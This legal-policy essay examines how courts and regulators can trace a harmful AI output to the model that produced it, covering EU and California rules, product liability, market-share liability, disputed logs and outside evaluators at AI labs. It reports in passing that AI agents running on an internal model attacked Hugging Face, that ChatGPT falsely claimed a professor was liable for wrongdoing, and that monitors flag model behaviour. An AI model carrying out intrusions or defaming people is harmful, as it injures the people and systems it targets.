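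The Code requires little information about the source. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content. Signatories are encouraged to add the time and the names of the system and company, and they "may" add the model identifier and version number. Logging is also optional. The Code does require that anyone who runs a detection tool be able to download a signed result containing a hash of the tested content and the time of the test. This could be useful in court because the other side can't easily claim that the result belongs to a different text.

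California's AI Transparency Act goes further by requiring the hidden disclosure to give, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time, and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. The law applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It does not cover text, but if it did, the disclosure would give the accountant nearly all the information he lacks.

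The state incident laws, by contrast, address catastrophic risks, so a false statement about one accountant would be far below their thresholds. SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date and a short description, but need not include the model version. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours.

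None of these laws settles who is responsible for a harmful output whose marks have disappeared. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says it is unclear how liability would be divided along the supply chain if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. It adds that the first draft of the EU Code imposed firm duties on signatories that supply models, while the final version only encourages them to build in watermarking. A company that puts its own name on someone else's model remains responsible for the marks even if it relies on the model's developer to make them.

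### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The most serious objection is about privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a duty to keep every chat would put all of them at risk to help the few who later need evidence. A watermark for each user also threatens privacy, because whoever controls the detector could use it to unmask a whistleblower. To limit these risks, the European Commission's Code states that its logging measure does not create "a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts", and it requires companies that log outputs to delete them once they have served their purpose.

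WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, thinks an earlier draft of the Code took this caution too far. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) proposes making information about tools and models mandatory and protecting by default any information that could lead back to a person. The final Code still makes both optional. Under California's law, which makes a similar distinction, public detection tools must show information about the system but not personal information.

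This answer is convincing for records of which model version wrote a reply, because they reveal almost nothing about the person who requested it. It is less convincing for records of who operated the system, because any record that identifies an anonymous operator also reduces the privacy of every other user.

The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement by saying that technical standards were late and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in companies' costs. The marks seem cheap. Anthropic says that its watermark uses no extra tokens and barely affects speed. A basic log should be cheap too. If a provider handled a billion requests a day and kept 500 bytes on each (enough for the time, the version, the main settings and a hash), six months of records would take up about 91 terabytes. Storing them would cost less than $2,000 a month at a typical cloud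 price of about $20 per terabyte a month. Keeping full conversations would cost much more, as would the staff needed to secure them and answer requests for access, so cost is a stronger objection to complete logs than to a record of versions.

Companies also worry that detailed logs would expose trade secrets, such as their hidden instructions or the way they route requests between models, but they could be required to keep records without publishing them. A provider could label each reply with a meaningless code, such as "7F3A", and privately keep the list that matches codes to versions and settings. Competitors would learn nothing from the code, while a court could require the provider to disclose the matching entry under a protective order.

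## The view that victims should not have to prove which model harmed them

If nobody kept a log showing which model answered a customer, a customer who sues over the answer normally loses, because the claimant has the burden of proof. Some lawyers and legislators think this is wrong. They argue that the injured person has the least access to the evidence and should not lose a good claim because he cannot name the model. They also argue that the company that could have kept the log should bear the risk that it is missing.

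Courts have reasoned like this for centuries. In the 1722 English case *Armory v Delamirie*, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice kept its stones. Nobody could prove what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

A court can also make the operator pay regardless of which model it used. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, an argument that *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) treats as typical of how technology companies respond to harm from their AI. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay, although the airline had not explained what kind of chatbot it used.

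### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU will soon apply much of this reasoning to physical injuries. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. The directive's recitals, its introductory explanatory paragraphs, add that a substantial update counts as a new product from the day of the change. An older chatbot could therefore come under the new rules when its provider replaces the model, so the version's date may matter even if the victim does not have to name the version.

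Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website under its own name. Its software sends each question to one of three models, each made by a different developer, and the record of which model answered is gone. A customer asks how much of a medicine he can take, follows the answer and ends up in hospital.

He can sue the chain without identifying the model. A company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on it counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defective components it built in. The chain can then try to recover the money from the responsible developer, but to do that it has to work out which model answered. The directive leaves that problem with the chain, which set up the router and could have kept its log.

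Under the directive, a claimant who cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or similar company in the EU can also ask the seller to name one, or to name its own supplier. A seller that does neither within a month is liable itself. This gives sellers a reason to respond, but a chain of three resellers could still take three months to answer.

Once the customer has sued and shown enough to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to order the chain to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can require the chain to present technical evidence in an understandable form, and according to the recitals, the chain may have to compile new documents from the data it holds. The directive does not regulate disclosure before a lawsuit or by third parties, so if the customer sues only the chain, national law determines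 whether he can get the developers' logs.

Several presumptions make the case easier to prove:

| What the court finds | What it presumes | How this might arise |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant has failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective | The chain withholds its hidden instructions |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The chatbot lacks a logging function that the law requires |
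| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective | The chatbot recommends 100 times the dose on the packet |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | A wrong dose leads to an overdose |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The customer cannot show why the model chose that dose |

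The chain can rebut any of these, but the customer does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make his case hard to prove.

### What the claimant must still prove

The customer still has to prove his injury, as well as the defect and the causal link where no presumption applies. He also needs evidence that the chatbot gave him that answer. To sue one of the developers, he has to show that that developer's model was involved, because none of the presumptions covers who made a component.

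The directive also leaves victims with some of the risk of a missing log. Defendants must disclose only evidence at their disposal. If the chain deleted its log before anyone complained, and no law required it to keep one, the presumption for failing to disclose probably does not apply. The presumption for a missing logging function applies only if the law requires that function, and the EU has postponed its main logging duties for AI until at least December 2027.

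The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they do not use purely for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. It would not compensate the accountant whom a lender's assistant called a fraudster, because the recitals exclude purely economic losses and privacy violations. Under the recitals, information is also not a product, so the pharmacy chain could argue that a wrong dose is just bad information, like a mistake in an e-book. The customer could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. This seems the better argument because the directive expressly covers AI systems, but no court has yet ruled on the point.

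Many countries were also late to pass the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, less than four months before the deadline, that three of the 27 member states had passed them and twelve had drafts. Until a country passes these laws, claimants there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier tests than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on national deviations. Businesses have the opposite worry, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to clarify the presumptions.

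The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs product liability. It is doubtful whether that Act covers software supplied online.

### Responsibility after someone modifies a model

The pharmacy chain could instead have downloaded one open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own leaflets. The directive treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and must either create a new danger or increase an existing one.

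In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that companies that substantially modify general-purpose AI models become manufacturers under this rule. The changes they describe range from writing a prompt, to adjusting settings and adding documents, to fine-tuning and distillation. To decide which changes are substantial, they propose combining a computing-power threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk.

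Fine-tuning a downloaded model is clearly outside the developer's control. Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers. The developer may keep legal control if it authorises the change, but merely making the change possible is not consent.

The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is easy to apply to a bicycle with new brakes but harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original model, testing whether it behaves in the same way, and attributing the fault to the customisation if it does not. This is sensible but needs a lot of testing. If the original model gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that it won't do so in 100 tests, and its developer would wrongly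 appear blameless.

Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so the pharmacy chain could not shift liability to a hobbyist who had published the model.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The accountant would have to rely on national rules about fault, which the Commission had planned to adapt with a separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the main provisions would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. The evidence orders covered only high-risk systems, so they probably would not have helped the accountant.

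The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, because it judged that governments were unlikely to agree on it. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice appeared on 6 October. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that one of the Parliament's committees had considered the proposal "premature and unnecessary".

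The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents have revived the argument. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates companies' conduct and does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

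### Alternative liability: two hunters and one shot

American courts have two doctrines for cases where the claimant cannot tell which defendant caused the harm. One, alternative liability, comes from *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men. Both fired at a bird that flew between them and Summers, although they could see him 75 yards away. A pellet hit his eye, and nobody could establish whose gun it came from.

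Because the two sources were equally likely, Summers could not show that either man had more likely than not caused the injury. The court still held each of them liable for the whole loss. Both had been negligent towards him, and both might escape liability if he had to prove which one had injured him. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can".

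English courts made a comparable exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) for workers who had developed an asbestos cancer after exposure at several employers, and have kept it narrow.

If the pharmacy chain were bankrupt, an American customer might invoke this doctrine against the three developers behind the router. All three can be in court, so the number of defendants is no obstacle. Shifting the burden could also produce good evidence, since a developer with complete request logs could search them for the customer's question and show that its model never received it.

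The difficulty is that both hunters fired towards Summers, but only one model answered the customer. The customer would have to show that all three developers acted wrongfully, for example by releasing models that readily recommended dangerous doses. If one developer had tested its model carefully and taken reasonable precautions, an innocent company might have supplied the answer, and the usual reason for shifting the burden of proof to the other two would no longer apply.

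The doctrine does not work for an anonymous fake image that any of fifty generators could have made. If they are all equally likely, each has a 2% chance of being the source. Some developers may be impossible to find, and many may have done nothing wrong. Someone also chose to make the image, whereas nobody but the hunters caused Summers's injury.

### Market-share liability: a drug from about 200 companies

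The other doctrine comes from the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. Sindell developed a bladder tumour, which she attributed to the drug, and sued several manufacturers. She could not find out whose pills her mother had taken, because about 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, pharmacists had used whatever brand was in stock, and many years had passed.

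The court refused to apply *Summers* as it stood because the company responsible might not be among the defendants. It also declined to hold the whole industry jointly liable. An earlier court had been willing to do that for six makers of blasting caps, but had warned against doing the same for an industry of countless small producers.

Instead, four of the seven judges based liability on market share. Sindell claimed that six or seven companies had sold 90% of the DES. If she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after she was born.

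The Supreme Court of California later held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that a single company with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court confirmed that each company pays only its own share. A claimant who sues companies with 60% of the market therefore recovers at most 60% of her loss.

Market shares would be easy to find in the router case. Even without a log, the developers' bills to the pharmacy chain would show roughly how much each model had been used. If model A had handled 70% of the questions, model B 20% and model C 10%, their developers could divide the damages in those proportions.

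For the fake image, even the market is hard to define. It could include all generated images or only realistic pictures of people, and nobody counts the images that people make with open-weight models on their own computers. The developer of a generator that reliably refuses to depict real people might get out of the case, but would have to prove that nobody had got round the refusal. Market-share liability probably fails here too, unless other evidence first reduces the fifty candidates to a few with known shares.

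### Models are less alike than pills

Lior is one of the few scholars who apply market-share liability to AI. She argues that a few large companies dominate the industry, that their models work in similar ways and that some harms may take years to appear, as they did with DES. Companies that might have to pay for harm from unidentified products would also have more reason to keep track of their own. Lior acknowledges that courts have rarely used the doctrine outside DES cases, mainly because they require fungible (interchangeable) products, such as pills made from one formula.

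AI models seem to fail that test. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely claimed that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, but ChatGPT 4.0 did not. So even two versions of one company's product can carry different risks. Henderson et al. oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI speech, and want courts to consider how a particular system works.

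One reply is that products can be different without being different in the relevant way. In 2005, Wisconsin's highest court let a boy poisoned by lead paint sue several makers of lead pigment, although their pigments were not chemically identical. The state legislature later restricted such claims. But the reply works only if the products are about equally dangerous, and AI models may not be. Here is what could happen in the router case if they made mistakes at different rates:

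| Model | Share of questions | How often it gives a dangerous dose | Share of all dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Once in 10,000 answers | 19% |
| B | 20% | Once in 1,000 answers | 54% |
| C | 10% | Once in 1,000 answers | 27% |

The second main objection is that careful companies pay for careless ones. If the court divided the damages by market share, A's developer would pay 70% although its model gave only 19% of the dangerous answers. The developer would also have less reason to make its model safer, because it would still pay 70% of the damages for the other models' mistakes.

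The dissenting judges in *Sindell* also objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning, arguing that group lawsuits could provide remedies for AI injuries that claimants cannot prove individually. But the majority's answer assumes that every company's pills were equally dangerous.

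A court could answer the objection by dividing damages according to how many of the dangerous answers each model probably gave, as in the table's last column. This would be fairer and would reward safety, but experts would have to measure each version's error rate on similar questions. In this example, they would also find that B was more likely than not the source, so the customer might not need the doctrine at all.

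Other proposals would ease the claimant's burden without dividing liability by market share. Lior also supports treating an AI agent rather like an employee and holding every company that had enough control over it jointly liable for the harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence as the basis of liability but add a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability law, which can let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. That would help the customer to prove that something was wrong with the model, but not to prove whose model it was.

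### Adverse inferences from missing records

If a company has lost a log, a court may be able to assume that the log would have hurt the company's case, which is called an adverse inference. Several US federal appeals courts used to allow this inference when a company had merely been negligent. A 2015 revision to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure ended this practice for electronic records, although *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, notes that the older law still applies to physical evidence.

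The customer now gets an adverse inference only if the pharmacy chain meant to deprive him of its router log. If it did, the judge can also decide the whole case against the chain, and the customer does not have to show separately that losing the log hurt his case. If the chain was merely careless, he can expect at most a milder remedy, such as permission to tell the jury about the loss. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule does not apply until the chain has a duty to preserve evidence.

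The 2015 revision rests on the reasoning that a log lost by accident might have helped either side, so the loss is little evidence of what the log contained. That is a good argument if an adverse inference is meant to estimate the missing facts. People who want the record-keeper to bear the risk are instead trying to give companies a reason to look after logs. They also think that if someone has to suffer from a careless loss, it should be the company that caused it. The EU directive comes closer to this view, because its presumption for failing to disclose evidence doesn't depend on the company's intent.

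An adverse inference also works only against the party that lost the record. If the pharmacy chain destroyed the router log, a court has no reason to presume anything against the three developers. The federal rule does not govern state courts, which have their own rules on lost evidence. Some of the best-known suits over harm from chatbots, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, began in state court.

### Criminal cases

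None of these civil rules can replace proof of identity in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court's decision in *In re Winship* (1970) made that burden a constitutional requirement. The court in *Summers* mentioned an earlier Oregon decision that applied the hunters' rule in a criminal case, but added that courts in such cases had treated the hunters as acting together. Three developers who each sold a model to the same pharmacy chain were not acting together in that sense.

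Supporters of shifting the burden can reply that they are concerned with who pays for an injury, not who deserves punishment. A developer that pays 20% of a customer's damages has not admitted that its model produced the harmful answer, and no jury has found that it did.

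## Whether a company's own records can be trusted in court

A provider's log can show which model wrote a harmful reply, but only if the log is complete and accurate. Courts have handled few disputes over AI logs, so the best guide is older cases about accounting software, a car's crash data, a breath-test device and DNA software. In each case, one side controlled the system or its records, and the other side had to fight for access.

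How far a court can trust a company's record depends largely on whom the record helps. If a chatbot company's log shows that its own model recommended a dangerous dose, the log is strong evidence, because the company is unlikely to have invented it. A log showing that no such conversation took place helps the company, so it needs more checking.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran branches, entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and often as evidence of theft or false accounting.

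Computer records became easier to use as evidence in English criminal trials in April 2000, when Parliament's 1999 repeal of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 took effect. The section had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or at least that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the repeal, partly because the requirement was hard to meet for complex systems and did little to reveal errors. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Harris, 2025).

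A defendant who has some evidence of a fault can rebut the presumption. But the evidence about Horizon was mostly in Fujitsu's support records, and the Post Office decided whether to ask for them. The Post Office was also the alleged victim, the investigator and, in most cases, the prosecutor.

The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her expert wanted more of Fujitsu's records, but the judge did not accept the missing records as a reason to halt the case. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution about the Horizon system. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that affected about 40 branches. They warned in the meeting notes that it could affect cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but the Post Office did not tell the defence about the bug. A jury convicted Misra in October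 2010, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900.

The faults came out mainly through a civil suit by 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Their expert got access to Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a list of problems its support staff had dealt with. The log had thousands of entries, some describing faults that had changed branch accounts, although the Post Office's lawyers had called it a red herring.

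In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had bugs that could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

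The presumption still seems to be in force. The Ministry of Justice consulted on whether to change it from January to April 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but does not seem to have announced a decision since. In July 2026, the government published the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), a response to two reviews of what prosecutors must give the defence. Stricter disclosure rules could help a future defendant in Seema Misra's position, but only if they also make prosecutors get the records from the supplier.

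Bringing back section 69 would probably not be enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective's testimony was enough to show that a shop's tills had been working properly. Section 69 was also in force in the 1990s, when some Post Office branches used Capture, an earlier accounting program. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group sees a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture are unsafe. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated.

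American federal courts have no equally general presumption, but a certificate under Rule 902(13) could have a similar effect if the other side cannot learn enough to challenge it.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

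The car had recorded video and other data from the moments before the crash. Police and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Tesla for the data, and for years the company said it did not have them. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. He also found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted the original. Tesla later found the copy on its servers and said it had made an honest mistake.

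In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting it in July. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

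The verdict was about Tesla's responsibility for the crash, so it does not establish that the company hid the data on purpose. But even if Tesla was honest, the case shows that a company can fail for years to find an important record on its own servers. The mistake was discovered because the car's computer was outside Tesla's control, and someone harmed by a hosted chatbot usually has no equivalent device.

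### Breath tests and DNA software in New Jersey

Police in New Jersey use a device called the Alcotest to measure drivers' blood alcohol. The manufacturer, Draeger, kept its source code secret, and defendants wanted to examine it. The state's Supreme Court ordered Draeger to disclose the code for independent review. The reviewers found errors, including one that could produce a wrong result when police took a third breath sample.

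In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court nevertheless accepted the device as reliable, subject to conditions that included software changes, a searchable database of results and recalibration twice a year. Five years later, lawyers for 20 drivers complained that the state had not made the changes. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that the court rejected their challenge. So a fault found by an independent examination may not be fixed promptly.

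Reviewing the code also could not reveal a later problem with the calibrations. Prosecutors accused a police sergeant of skipping a required temperature check and falsely certifying that he had done it. In 2018, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that results from machines calibrated without this check were inadmissible, which affected more than 20,000 tests.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) dealt with software that interprets mixtures of DNA. Police had seen two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Samples from the guns were unsuitable for ordinary DNA analysis, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program owned by Cybergenetics that calculates a likelihood ratio comparing the suspect with an unrelated person. The program linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask.

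Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read it under video surveillance, provided the expert took only handwritten notes and accepted an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. The company's co-founder, who was also the prosecution's expert, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The defence expert objected that he also needed to run the code.

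The appeals court found that Pickett had shown the required specific need for the code and for records of tests, bugs and changes, and held that he was entitled to them under a suitable protective order. The court was influenced by the example of FST, a program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge forced the city to disclose FST's code, a review showed that the program did not work as intended.

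The organisation Upturn also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Those studies therefore could not rule out errors introduced by a later change, a concern that applies directly to AI.

Some of the evidence for code review is disputed. The court in *Pickett* wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele, after its maker had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) replied that several briefs in the case had given incorrect information about its software. In a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey denied that code review had revealed catastrophic errors in STRmix. The *Pickett* ruling decided only who could examine TrueAllele and did not decide whether the program worked.

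### How an AI log can mislead

An AI provider's log may lack an entry for innocent reasons. The provider may have agreed not to keep some business customers' requests, and software can fail to log a request that ends in an error. If a provider searches its log and finds nothing, a court needs to know whether the log would have contained the chat. Many APIs attach a unique identifier to every reply, so if the customer's software saved a genuine identifier that is missing from the provider's log, that would reveal a gap.

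Even when a log is complete, an extract used as evidence can mislead. In 2012, the Post Office's Horizon system lost its connection while a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, was processing a customer's £76.09 phone bill, and it automatically reversed the payment. The extract that Post Office investigators normally used did not make clear that the system, not the subpostmaster, had reversed the payment, though Fujitsu could tell from more detailed data.

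To produce records for a court, an AI provider's engineer would select some columns from a large log and export them as a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet could leave out the retrieved documents, or show only the last of three replies to the same question, and a hash of the spreadsheet would not reveal the omission. The claimant should therefore ask for the query that produced the export and for the raw entries behind the disputed chat.

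A log can also name the wrong model if it records the one the customer requested instead of the one that answered. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the service was moving some of their conversations to models they had not chosen. OpenAI explained that it was testing a router that switched models for sensitive messages. A user could therefore truthfully testify that he had selected GPT-4o even though another model wrote the reply that harmed him. A reseller's logs may also repeat an incorrect name from its supplier.

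Often only the provider's engineers can explain these details, and they work for the defendant. In the Post Office case, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded in 2013 that the Fujitsu engineer who had testified against Misra had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Honest engineers can also give unreliable evidence. They tend to trust a system they built, and they may answer a lawyer's question without mentioning a fault in a different part of the software.

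Trade secrecy is probably easier to deal with. The court in *Pickett* wrote that intellectual property law was never meant to hide relevant information from parties to a criminal prosecution. Civil claimants do not have the same constitutional rights as criminal defendants, but American civil courts often let experts inspect secret code under protective orders, especially in patent cases. An expert who only has to establish which version answered a customer may not need the model's weights. The logging code, the router's rules and a record of which versions the provider was running that day could be enough.

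### Most business records are accurate

Defenders of company records can reply that these cases are famous because they are unusual. Companies, including AI providers, depend on their computer records and would quickly get into trouble if the records were often wrong. This is a good reason to admit logs without a long hearing every time.

A system's overall reliability is a weaker reason to believe an entry that someone disputes than a typical entry. In the *Bates* litigation, the Post Office's expert calculated that bugs in its Horizon accounting system were very unlikely to explain the claimants' shortfalls, given how many accounts the system had handled. The judge rejected his analysis. The general difficulty with this kind of argument is that theft is rare too. Suppose a system creates a large false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and subpostmasters steal that much in one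 account in 20,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time, but two thirds of the large shortfalls are false.

A low error rate protects a log against weak challenges. If a log names the wrong model once in 10,000 entries, and a claimant has evidence that is 100 times as probable if the entry is wrong as if it is right, the chance that the entry is wrong is still only about 1%. But somebody has to measure the error rate, and an average can hide where the errors are. Most of the endpoints in Parikh's audit matched their names, but the one that served Gemma as Llama may have been wrong every time, so the industry's average would be of little use to that provider's customers.

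The second half of the reply, that independent examiners can check whatever is in doubt, is more convincing, because they can measure such things. They found errors in the Alcotest, and the experts in *Bates* found problems that had been missed in years of criminal trials. But these examinations can be very expensive. The *Bates* claimants settled for £57.75 million, and about £46 million of it went to legal and funding costs. Someone with a $20,000 claim could not pay for an examination on that scale, although checking one chat against a provider's raw log should cost far less.

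Examiners can find a bug in logging code years later if the company has kept the old version, but they cannot recover a request that was never logged. If someone entered the wrong model name by hand, examining the code may not reveal the error, just as examining the Alcotest's code could not show whether the sergeant had checked the temperature. A court can reasonably rely on an ordinary log when nothing contradicts it. But if a provider uses its own log to deny responsibility, the court should insist on checking it against something the provider does not control, such as the customer's records or a hash that an outsider received at the time.

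### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could check an incident much sooner than an expert in a lawsuit. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had "employee-like access". Six METR employees use Anthropic's internal tools at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

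OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the conditions on what the team may publish.

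| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories, and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors flagged | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
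| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier runs | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Suppose an internal test at one of these companies led to another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. METR's team at Anthropic could probably start looking at the records within days, and Anthropic could not veto its findings. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, so an incident in a different run might be outside its scope. Transluce could ask OpenAI for more access and, if OpenAI refused, tell the public about the refusal.

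The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Transluce could not publish its findings about that model, but the unredacted findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had relabelled a log, Apollo would need confirmation from OpenAI or its own proof to report this. Otherwise, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

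Redactions can also leave outsiders with a conclusion they cannot check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written earlier under stricter terms. It used only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

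A published report offered to prove what happened would probably be hearsay, so the evaluators might have to testify. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from a subpoena, but the company could ask the judge to limit what the evaluators revealed. The opposing side would also want to see the evidence redacted from the report.

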